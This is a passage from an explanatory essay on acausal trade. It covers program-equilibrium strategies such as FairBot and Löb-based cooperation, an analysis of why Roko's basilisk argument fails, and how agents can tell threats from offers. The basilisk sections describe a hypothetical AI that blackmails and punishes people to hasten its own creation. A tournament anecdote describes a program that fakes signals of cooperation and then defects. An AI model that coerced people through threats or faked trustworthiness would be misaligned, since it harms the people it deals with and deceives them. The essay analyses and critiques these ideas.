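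Game theorists have looked for an answer in program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs that no player could improve on by submitting a different one. Players in a program game do have some contact, because someone has to hand over the code. Even a CDT agent therefore has reason to submit a cooperative program, since the other program will read it and respond. Two civilisations that never meet would have to infer each other's code, and program games show what they could achieve if they managed to.

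### Running the same procedure

An agent who knows that her partner runs exactly the same decision procedure on the same information is in the same position as the player facing her own copy. Here, EDT and FDT agents give, while a CDT agent keeps.

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Critch (2016) calls it IsMeBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and neither can gain by switching, because IsMeBot gives nothing to any other program. Oesterheld told Daniel Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that researchers invented program games around 1984 and then reinvented them about three times, and that the early papers all found this program.

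IsMeBot is very fragile. Two versions of it defect on each other if one has an extra space or comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but acausal traders have no way to do this. Oesterheld finds it easy to imagine copies among computer programs, since two copies of the same language model can end up playing each other. He finds it hard to say how similar two people are, even brothers who grew up together.

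There is also less to gain from trading with a copy. Trade is most valuable between agents who want different things or have different abilities, and such agents are unlikely to have identical decision procedures. Their procedures might still match at a more abstract level, though that would be hard to establish.

### Simulating the partner

An agent that can simulate its partner doesn't need to resemble it to trade with it. The obvious program runs the partner's code, with its own code as the input, and cooperates if and only if the simulated partner does. This works if only one agent does it, but if both do, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on, and neither program ever produces an answer.

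Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) ends this regress by adding a little randomness. His program cooperates with some small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that, and so on back to the original pair, which always cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move, though here the earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

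The program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent gives with probability q. Oesterheld's program then gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent gains on average

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

The opponent's average earnings increase with q as long as ε is less than two-thirds. If ε is 0.05, an opponent that always gives earns 2 and one that never gives earns 0.15. The program loses an average of 0.05 against the one that never gives.

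Making ε smaller protects the program better but makes it slower. Two such programs need (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 0.05 and 99 when it is 0.01. Filan thought this wasteful because nearly all the simulations only start another one. Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could detect this, pick the depth of the chain at random and skip the intermediate steps.

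The method runs into more serious trouble with three players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that a program that simulates both of its opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is small, the expected number of simulations grows without limit. They solved this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. The programs can then sustain any outcome that each player strictly prefers to the worst the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation alone cannot sustain all of these outcomes without shared random numbers, which parties that never communicate would struggle to obtain.

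Oesterheld's program also gives to a partner that would have given anyway. He compared such a partner to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and agreed that nobody would want to give to the rock. He thought this would be difficult to fix, because a program that tests how its partner would respond to giving and to keeping has to run two simulations at every level, so the number of simulations again grows exponentially.

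### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program called FairBot uses proofs instead of simulations. It searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof is about what the opponent does, so the layout of the opponent's code doesn't matter. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

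When FairBot meets itself, the two copies cooperate if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each copy seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and he reports that all of them either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

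Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if some statement is provable, then it is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "two FairBots cooperate with each other". FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of this, so the system can easily prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. The statement therefore has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate, and neither has to go first.

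This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. If two programs each searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when they found one, then by the same theorem both would defect. Filan described the proof as a self-fulfilling prophecy, so whoever writes the program has to choose a prophecy that leads to a good outcome.

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and others had shown how purely logical versions of these agents cooperate, but no computer could run them. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough,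 the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For an efficient proof system, f need only grow faster than the logarithm of k.

Critch used this to show that agents in a class he calls G-fair cooperate with each other. An agent is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof, of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, that its opponent cooperates. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is a function that grows fast enough for the agent to handle longer opponents. Any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their limits are above a certain threshold, even if they have different authors and limits and one is far more complicated than the other. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that requires more than proof of its partner's cooperation before cooperating, and Critch did not work out how high the threshold is.

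He saw the result as a challenge to CDT. Two FairBots could run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer affects the other, so a causal analysis suggests that either FairBot could have done better by printing "defect". But FairBot logically cannot cooperate while its opponent defects, so the opponent could never have got that payoff. Each FairBot benefits from its decision because the other read its code before that decision was made.

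The parties can also use different methods. Suppose a program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and its opponent is Oesterheld's simulating program. The proof is easy to find because the simulating program either cooperates anyway or copies the move its simulation predicts. The first program therefore cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

### Payor's lemma

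Löb's theorem is hard to grasp intuitively. Critch's 2023 paper *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a simpler proof of cooperation among a group of agents, using a lemma by James Payor. It takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

Critch explained the lemma without symbols in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Call a group trustworthy if it will in fact cooperate whenever it verifies that it will cooperate, where verifying something means proving it. Now assume that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The lemma says that such a group does cooperate. The proof goes as follows:

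1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, since it then cooperates whatever it has verified.
2. So if the group can verify that it cooperates, it can verify that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, a group that verifies its own trustworthiness cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 imply that if the group verifies that it cooperates, it does cooperate. That is what being trustworthy means, so the group is trustworthy.
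5. The steps so far are a proof of this, so the group can verify that it is trustworthy.
6. By assumption, it cooperates.

Each member checks whether the group would hold together if everyone believed it would, and joins if so. The members don't need to trust each other at the outset.

A conditional with a false premise counts as true, so one reader worried that these agents would also cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation existed, which would be strange and self-destructive. Another commenter replied that this can never happen, since by Löb's theorem the agents cannot prove that no such argument exists.

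Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to which proof system each party uses. Even if an agent is confident that two systems are both sound, the choice between them can determine whether she and her partner cooperate. The theorem also fails for degrees of belief. I can think that my opinion about a statement is very probably accurate without thinking the statement is probably true, for instance because I am confident that it is false. Demski thought Payor's lemma looked more promising for agents who deal in probabilities, but he had not yet found a decision procedure based on it. Acausal traders would need a probabilistic version of the lemma, because nobody can prove anything about a civilisation that may not exist, but LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still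 describes such a version as only a possibility.

### Are arguments cheaper than simulations?

Stories about acausal trade often have one civilisation simulate another, which is itself simulating the first, until they reach some agreement. Critch thinks this is inefficient. If each side instead writes out an argument about the other, the argument can refer to itself and confirm itself in a few steps, as in Payor's lemma, without nesting simulations inside simulations.

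The simplest kind of nested simulation never ends. Oesterheld's version does end, but it still takes about 1/ε rounds, whereas two agents relying on Löb's theorem need only a proof whose length doesn't depend on any ε. This saves work in writing out and checking the proof, but finding one can take a lot of computation. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a program that simply tried them all would soon have too many to check.

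Some partners are also easier to run than to reason about. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while a simulating program needs only to run it. Arguments therefore take less effort between agents whose reasoning is clear enough to argue about. They can also help a trader who has neither her partner's code nor a way to run it, because one argument can apply to a whole class of agents, as Critch's theorem about G-fair agents does. But she would still need some reason to think that her partner belongs to the class.

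### When the partner may not exist

In a program game, both players are known to exist. Suppose instead that each agent assigns only probability p to the other's existence, and that both follow the policy of giving if they exist. An agent who exists gives up 1 and receives 3 with probability p, so her expected gain is 3p − 1. The joint policy is worth following when p is greater than one third. For example, she gains 0.5 on average if p is 0.5 and loses 0.25 if p is 0.25. This condition is the inequality p × Δ × H > c with H = 3, c = 1 and Δ = 1, since each agent gives exactly when the other would.

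Here the size of the gift is fixed. In Armstrong's *Acausal trade*, a series of posts from 2017, the agents choose how much to give. His model puts the agents in separate rooms. Once you have raised your partner's utility by x, raising it further lowers your own at a rate of x per unit, so raising it by x in total lowers yours by x²/2. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

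Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. Each unit of help she gives brings a unit in return only with probability q, so she stops giving when the marginal cost reaches q. She gives q units at a cost of q²/2 and expects q × q = q² in return, so her expected net gain is q²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists | Help given | Cost | Expected help received | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
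| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". When a partner becomes half as likely to exist, the trade becomes a quarter as valuable, because the partner is less likely to exist and gives less if it does. Unlike the fixed trade, this one never becomes worthless, because an agent gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of help.

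Uncertainty about the partner's values, or about whether it will keep to the deal, has the same effect as uncertainty about its existence. Having fewer partners doesn't always cause the double decrease on its own. If everyone knows who is in the network and each agent has to be helped separately, the gains fall only in proportion to the number of partners. They fall faster if one action can help several partners at once, because that advantage disappears as partners drop out.

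How much is lost also depends on what sort of deal the agents think they are making. *Acausal trade* notes that if two agents could never both exist, neither would have any reason to help the other. Some agents join only if they can see an actual gain for themselves, which makes the double decrease worse. The double decrease would vanish under a deal made before anyone knew who would exist. Armstrong mostly set such deals aside, and his agents owe nothing to beings who can't repay them.

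Armstrong had expected to find subtle theoretical problems, but concluded that most of the remaining problems were practical. Agents may be so unusual that nobody can work out which ones exist. They may want things that are hard to combine, or have incompatible ideas of a fair division. A program equilibrium doesn't settle the division either, because one player can give every time while the other gives only 60% of the time. In the 1-for-3 trade, the first player then gains 0.8 on average and the second 2.4, so both still do better than with no trade. Some agents may also have been designed not to trade acausally. Still, Armstrong thought there might be so many possible agents that a good deal of trade would happen anyway, although it would rest on extreme guesswork about partners the traders can only imagine.

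### Can real agents predict each other well enough?

The main objection is that agents, especially humans, can't guess well enough what the other will do to support a trade. Oesterheld told Filan that he might have a vague model of how Filan's brain works, but has no source code for it and can't run it. If two people in conversation know so little about each other, they are unlikely to know more about a being in a part of the universe that no signal can reach.

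The 1-for-3 trade shows how much the agents would need to know about each other. Suppose your partner predicts your choice with accuracy a and gives if it expects you to give. Then Δ is 2a − 1, and giving pays only if 3p(2a − 1) is greater than 1. If the partner certainly exists, it must be right more than 67% of the time. If it has an even chance of existing, it must be right more than 83% of the time, and if p is one third or less, even perfect accuracy isn't enough. You must also predict your partner, since it might give to everyone or to nobody. If you think there is a 50% chance that the partner exists, and a 60% chance that it trades conditionally if it does, the combined probability is 0.3. That is below one third, so giving doesn't pay however well the partner can predict you.

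Each agent would also prefer to be trusted without giving, since an agent whose partner wrongly expects her to give gets 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained particular words. The winning program contained those words but defected anyway. In Filan's more recent tournament, many entrants looked for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", which is no harder to fake.

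I cannot trick a perfect predictor into expecting me to give, because it will predict that I give only if I do. But if a distant civilisation forecasts my choice only from general facts about my species, its forecast will be the same whatever I decide, so I save 1 by keeping. It can follow this reasoning as well as I can, so it has no reason to give to me. People normally solve this problem with contracts, reputations and retaliation, but agents who will never interact cannot use any of these.

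Defenders of acausal trade can answer that the gains might be much larger than 3 for 1. If a distant partner could give me 300 units for every unit I gave up, giving would be worthwhile even if p(2a − 1) were only slightly above 1 in 300. Such bargains are possible when each side can easily produce something the other values highly. But I would also have to guess what my partner values.

EDT's supporters can also deny that a trade requires the agents to inspect each other. On their view, it is enough that similar reasoners tend to choose alike, which is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds. Hofstadter's experiment with his friends suggests that this tendency may be weak among people.

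The objection is weaker for agents that can be open about how they decide. Oesterheld thinks institutions are already partly transparent, because they have laws and constitutions and consist of many people whom outsiders can question. He considers a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists a bit like a line of its source code. AI systems could go further by publishing their actual code, but they would have to be willing to do so. Firms that trade shares by algorithm, for example, keep their programs secret, because in a zero-sum contest a rival who could read them would profit at their expense.

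An agent gains nothing by publishing its code if its partner can never receive it. A far more capable partner might still be able to predict a human's choice by reconstructing the human's reasoning, but the human would have no way to check that the partner rewards those who give.

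## Does the argument of Roko's basilisk work?

The argument of Roko's basilisk doesn't work, mainly because nobody alive today knows a future AI's reasoning well enough to give it a reason to punish them. The basilisk is a hypothetical AI that punishes people who foresaw it and didn't help create it. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put someone in danger.

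### What Roko argued

Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010, in a post that offered altruistic donors a scheme combining gambling with acausal trade. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, had proposed an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning that it would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko thought such an AI might do something terrible for good reasons. His argument has four premises:

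1. The AI wants to have come into existence sooner, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved them.
2. It can commit itself to punishing people who foresaw it and did not do all they could to help.
3. Those people can predict that it would make this commitment.
4. Their prediction gives them a reason to help now, so the AI gains by making the commitment.

The people at risk were potential donors who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who had never considered the matter was safe, since the threat could not have influenced them. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

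According to LessWrong, Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI of this kind, because it would harm the people it was meant to serve. Many retellings instead present his argument as a demand for donations. In the comments, he asked for a design that could not use negative incentives against people trying to reduce the risks. He also offered donors a way out based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Under that interpretation, a donor who buys a lottery ticket and firmly resolves to give away the winnings will make an enormous donation in some branch.

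### Alice and Bob

LessWrong illustrates the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Alice lives first, but she knows all of Bob's program and is certain that he will exist. The program makes him do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. She therefore has a reason to leave him the money, although he has never sent her a message.

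Bob can't do this if he follows CDT. He would regard Alice's choice as already made and see no reason to spend resources on rewarding or punishing it. Alice would see this in his program and keep her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can recognise that Alice has in effect a copy of his program in her head, so what he does is correlated with what she expected him to do.

Complying pays Alice when p × Δ × H > c, but Bob needs a reason to punish her too. Suppose her help is worth G to him and punishing her costs him k. Let d be how much his being the kind of agent who punishes raises the probability that she helps, and let f be the probability that she refuses anyway. Being that kind of agent is worthwhile for Bob only if

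d × G > f × k.

If G is 100, k is 1, and Bob's disposition raises the probability that she helps from 0.50 to 0.52, he expects to gain 2 and to lose 0.48 by punishing her. If his disposition doesn't change that probability, he gains nothing and expects to lose 0.50.

Alice's fear makes d positive only if it depends on what Bob is really like, so that she would have been less afraid of a Bob who didn't punish. Her fear meets this condition because she has read his program.

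### Punishing people for the past

Commenters on Roko's post first objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. Once it exists, people have already helped or failed to help, and torturing them uses resources without changing what they did.

This reply is decisive if the AI follows CDT. The AI could bind itself to punish people only after it was built, and by then they would already have made the choices it wanted to influence. For a CDT agent, d is therefore zero, however much people knew about it in advance.

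An FDT agent does not reason this way, because it also considers what its decision implies about people who correctly predicted that decision years earlier. If such people exist, d can be positive, and the AI may have a reason to punish those who refused. In a 2014 comment that LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky acknowledged that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge this first objection. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on her decision can't dismiss the basilisk by saying that the past is fixed.

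Both the threatener and the target can use FDT, so it does not simply favour the threatener. Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether an FDT agent who had received a blackmail letter would want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. She would not, because blackmailers would send more letters to an agent who made such switches. People may not be able to adopt a general policy of refusing threats, but the basilisk argument has problems even if they can't.

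### Does anyone know enough to be threatened?

Alice has Bob's source code, while Roko's readers had only a description that Roko made up. A reader who imagines an AI that punishes would imagine the same thing even if the AI that people eventually build doesn't punish. Her fear therefore doesn't depend on the real AI, so d is zero, and even an AI that follows FDT gains nothing by punishing her.

Yudkowsky made the same point in his 2014 comment. In his theory, even two agents who are both trying to cooperate have to know certain things about each other to succeed. He believed that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

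A superintelligence could not solve this problem by understanding people perfectly. It might work out exactly what someone in 2010 thought about it, but it could not make her thoughts more accurate. Reconstructing her may also be impossible. RationalWiki, a site critical of the forum, argues in *Roko's basilisk* that an accurate simulation of a long-dead person would require an enormous amount of data that no longer exists. The superintelligence would be punishing that simulation, so the threat would deter her only if she regarded the simulation as herself or cared what happened to it.

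Some defenders reply that a person only needs to understand the AI's decision about whether to punish, not the whole AI, and that the reasoning behind this decision might be short enough for a human to follow. If the human and the AI both work through that reasoning, they are like two calculators doing the same sum.

But the human has to know that the AI's decision rests on this argument alone. An AI could follow the same steps and still reject the conclusion because of drawbacks, values or rivals that no human had thought of. The human who found the argument convincing would then be wrong about the AI. To rule this out, the human would have to know that nothing in a superintelligence's mind outweighs the short argument for punishing, and that would take the detailed knowledge that the defenders hoped to do without.

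Another defence is that punishment might use very few resources. For instance, the AI could punish people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the possible worlds where it exists. A lower k makes the threat worthwhile at a lower d, but if d is zero, the threat isn't worthwhile however small k is.

G may also be small. The science fiction writer Charles Stross pointed out that if a simple AI reaches superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, humans will have contributed only very indirectly to the result. He compared holding individuals responsible for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

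### Why carry the threat out?

A threatener does best if its target believes the threat and the threatener never has to carry it out. Yudkowsky compared this to defecting on a trusting partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The basilisk would therefore let people believe in the punishment but use no resources to carry it out.

Alice can rule out a bluff because she would notice if Bob planned one. A person without the AI's source code can't tell a bluffing AI from a sincere one, and the AI knows this. It could therefore save resources by not punishing her, without having lost any of her help.

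Two AI systems that knew each other very well might overcome the same difficulty in a trade, and both would want to, because each gains if the other can verify its intentions. The target of a threat has the opposite interest. If she can't verify that the AI would punish her, it has no reason to do so, and Yudkowsky asked why she would put in the effort to give it one. This is an important difference between acausal trade and acausal threats of this kind, which need the victim's help to become credible.

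Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round them. Unpublished objections can add little to an assessment of the argument, but the published ones are strong enough to reject it.

### Would a benevolent AI torture people?

Roko's first premise is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. The AI is supposed to act on what humanity values, and most people abhor torture and blackmail. Yudkowsky denied that anyone could call an AI that did these things "friendly" or "utilitarian". In a remark that RationalWiki reproduces, he put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at about zero. He added that if he had expected a design to behave that way, he would have built a different one.

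Roko could answer that punishment would do more good than harm. If the threat brought the AI into existence one day earlier, it would save about 150,000 lives, which a crude utilitarian might think worth the torture of a few thousand people. But this is a reason not to give an AI crude utilitarian values, and the AI in the argument was meant to have humanity's considered values. If people would reject the trade after thinking it through, an AI that accepted it would be a failure of the plan. Roko's warning would then be only that the plan could go wrong, which its supporters already believed.

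Later versions of the argument usually don't assume that the AI is benevolent. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it exists, so one with strange or selfish goals might also want to punish people for not creating it. This avoids the contradiction, but the target now has to guess which of countless possible AIs will exist, and some of them may punish her for helping the others. Roko made this objection in 2020, when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager.

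### Other attempts to repair the argument

One way to repair the argument is to suppose that people might deliberately build an AI that punishes non-builders, because they fear that someone else will build it first. They would not need to predict whether it punishes, because they would have programmed it to, so this version avoids the objection about knowledge. It also needs no unusual decision theory. However, it gives someone a reason to build the AI only if she expects others to build it. If nobody builds it, nobody suffers, so everyone who fears it would do better to help prevent it.

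*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* offers another repair, which relies on the chance that the person considering the argument is already in a simulation. Suppose that in the ordinary world one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to help create simulated people who will suffer if they refuse to do the same. Suppose instead that people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations of people asking this question, so that nearly everyone in it is asking. You are then about 10,000 times more likely to be asking the question on the second hypothesis than on the first.

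How much a factor of 10,000 matters depends on how likely the second hypothesis was to begin with. If its odds were one in a billion, they rise only to one in 100,000. The same method would support any story in which the universe is full of people thinking your present thought, including one in which simulators reward everyone who answers no. The post's author noticed that the reasoning might lead to solipsism, and later doubted whether it was sound, since on either hypothesis exactly one observer has the author's own experiences. A commenter added that the real choice is how much to take away from one's other goals for the simulator, not whether to do everything possible for it, and that the right amount may well be nothing.

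Other defenders have tried to make the threatener easier to model. In their version, an alien or a human controls an obedient superintelligence and uses it to look for people in other worlds who are thinking about acausal blackmail. The alien's mind is no more complicated than ours, so perhaps we can model it as well as it models us. But we can't predict a stranger we have no evidence about, however simple its mind, and the target doesn't know what the alien wants. When someone on the forum raised this case and suggested that the demand could be anything, even leaving a front door open on a Wednesday night, a critic replied that aliens can't coerce people who don't know what the aliens want. In terms of the inequality, no available act lowers the probability of harm, so Δ is zero.

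Some people accept that each repair is doubtful but argue that no single objection is conclusive, so a small probability of torture remains. Roko gave a figure of roughly 1 in 500 when he later wrote about the harm he feared from such ideas. If p × Δ were that high, complying would be worthwhile whenever the harm was more than 500 times as bad as complying, which torture easily could be. But the argument requires the right AI to exist, reason in the right way, be able to reconstruct the person, prefer punishing her to its other uses for the resources, and make a decision that really depends on hers. Even if each of these five conditions had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all five holding would be only 1 in 100,000. The last condition warrants a much lower probability than one in ten, because her prediction would have to track the reasoning of a mind she has never observed.

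### What Yudkowsky said and what the press reported

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within about four hours and banned the subject from the forum. Before that, he left an angry comment calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that only thinking in sufficient detail about blackmailing superintelligences could give them a motive to follow through. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to do this knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he knew it himself.

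Outsiders understandably took Yudkowsky's comment and the ban as signs that he believed the argument. He later said that he had never thought Roko's own scenario might be right. He worried instead that the whole class of possible variants might be dangerous, and he was shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would post it publicly. Someone can hold this view about how to handle potentially dangerous ideas and still think Roko's argument was wrong.

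In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and reported that at least some LessWrong members accepted everything the argument required. LessWrong replies that its users generally rejected the argument, and that the ban is the only contrary evidence any outlet has produced. The forum has an obvious interest in saying so, and the ban made its users' opinions hard to check. RationalWiki agrees that the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, but reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger.

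Later comments support the view that few people believed the argument. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014, forum members in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* mostly joked about it or complained about the ban. One guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had caused a hundred more people to hear of the idea. Yudkowsky eventually called removing the post "a huge mistake", and the forum lifted its ban in October 2015.

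A 2016 survey of the forum's current and former users asked whether they had ever felt anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole community. The answers also do not measure how many people accepted the argument, because people can feel anxious about an argument they reject.

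### Distress among readers

Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about being punished in this way. When Yudkowsky deleted the post, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko later said he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to it. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article partly because distressed readers were emailing them for help, and the ban had left those readers with little access to replies to the argument. The article recommends talking to other people and, if the anxiety persists, to a therapist. The forum's moderators still see newcomers who ask for reassurance about acausal blackmail and find a new worry after every answer. One moderator advised them to step back from the subject instead of trying to reason their way out of the worry.

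This distress gives a future AI no reason to carry out the threat, because readers would have been just as frightened if no AI were ever going to punish anyone. Some defenders of the argument nonetheless treat the distress as evidence that the argument works, since it shows that the threat can affect people.

In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's imagined AI, by contrast, was benevolent and punished people for doing too little to save the world. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, connected the group's beliefs with a broader conviction that AI will either bring utopia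 or kill everyone, which she thought was already partway to doomsday cult dynamics. The quoted passage shows that LaSota feared acausal punishment, but not how much that fear influenced her actions.

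## Can an agent refuse threats and still accept offers?

An agent can refuse threats and still accept offers if other agents can foresee her refusal, would lose by threatening her in vain, and agree with her about which proposals are threats. Some supporters of FDT and UDT expect rational agents to meet these conditions, and so to accept every deal that benefits both sides and ignore every threat. Acausal trade could then become common without acausal blackmail. But the conditions can fail, and an agent who refuses a threat when they do may suffer all the harm threatened.

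### Telling a threat from an offer

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what would have happened without it. Nozick examined this problem in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, published the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip the next morning's beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with the usual course of events, because the slave can escape a beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should never beat him.

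In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money says he will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The addict has no moral claim to the drugs, but the proposal still seems to be a threat because it takes away something he expected. Nozick suggested that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, the right baseline may be whichever the recipient prefers.

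Acausal proposals make this harder, because the parties have no shared history and so no usual course of events. Suppose a distant being will leave me with 0 if I comply and −10 if I refuse. It is threatening me with a loss of 10 if I would have had 0 without the proposal, but offering me a gain of 10 if I would have had −10. Δ and H are the same in both cases, so the inequality p × Δ × H > c holds for both or for neither. An agent who applies it to each proposal separately will therefore give in to threats as readily as she accepts offers.

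She can tell a threat from an offer by asking how the being would have treated her if it had known from the start that she would never respond. If it would have left her with 0, a policy of refusing protects her, and the proposal is a threat. If it would have left her with −10, refusing only makes her miss the gain, and the proposal is an offer. But she may be unable to find out what the being would have done.

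A being that wants her to comply can also exploit this test by making a habit of harming people and then offering to stop. Accepting would be better for her than refusing, but it would give other beings a reason to acquire the same habit. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann found it "quite difficult" to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trades, and thought that teaching AI systems to detect threats reliably might be a critical problem.

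### When a threat pays

As in the basilisk argument, let G be what a threatener gains if its target obeys and k what it pays to punish her. If she gives in with probability q, the threat earns it an average of

q × G − (1 − q) × k.

This is positive only when q is greater than k/(G + k). If G is 100 and k is 20, the threshold is 20/120, or one sixth. If the target gives in less often than that, the threat is unprofitable, so a threatener that can predict her has no reason to make it.

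The threshold falls as the threatener loses less by punishing. It is 1 in 21 when k is 5 and 1 in 101 when k is 1. As k approaches zero, the target has to refuse almost every time to deter the threat, and the threatener loses almost nothing when she refuses. If k is zero, even certain refusal gives the threatener no reason to stop, and if it enjoys punishing people, it gains when she refuses. This matters for acausal threats because a sufficiently powerful being might lose almost nothing by punishing one person.

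The formula also assumes that the threatener knows q for each target. Suppose it can't tell people apart, and that 20% of them always give in while the rest never do. With G at 100 and k at 20, threatening everyone earns it an average of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 per person. It therefore threatens everyone and punishes the 80% who refuse, even though their policy would have deterred a threatener that could tell who would refuse.

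### Giving in some of the time

Never giving in is the simplest way to deter threats, but an agent that follows this policy loses a lot if someone makes a threat anyway. Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game to describe a policy that loses less. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

Suppose an equal split is fair. A responder who accepts anything can expect an offer of $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but she gets nothing if he offers $4. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if she accepts. If she accepts with probability just under 5/6, he expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, which he could have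 had by offering an equal split.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer expects, just under | Responder expects, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | certain | exactly $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

These probabilities follow from the deterrence condition. A proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 gains an extra $1 if the responder accepts and loses $5 if the responder rejects, so G is 1, k is 5, and k/(G + k) is 5/6.

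The policy also works in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, he gets 3 more than his fair share if the other swerves and 102 less if she doesn't, so she can swerve with any probability below 102/105 without rewarding his commitment. If she swerves 97% of the time, he averages 1.85, which is less than 2. She averages −3.97, which is much better than the −100 she would get by never swerving.

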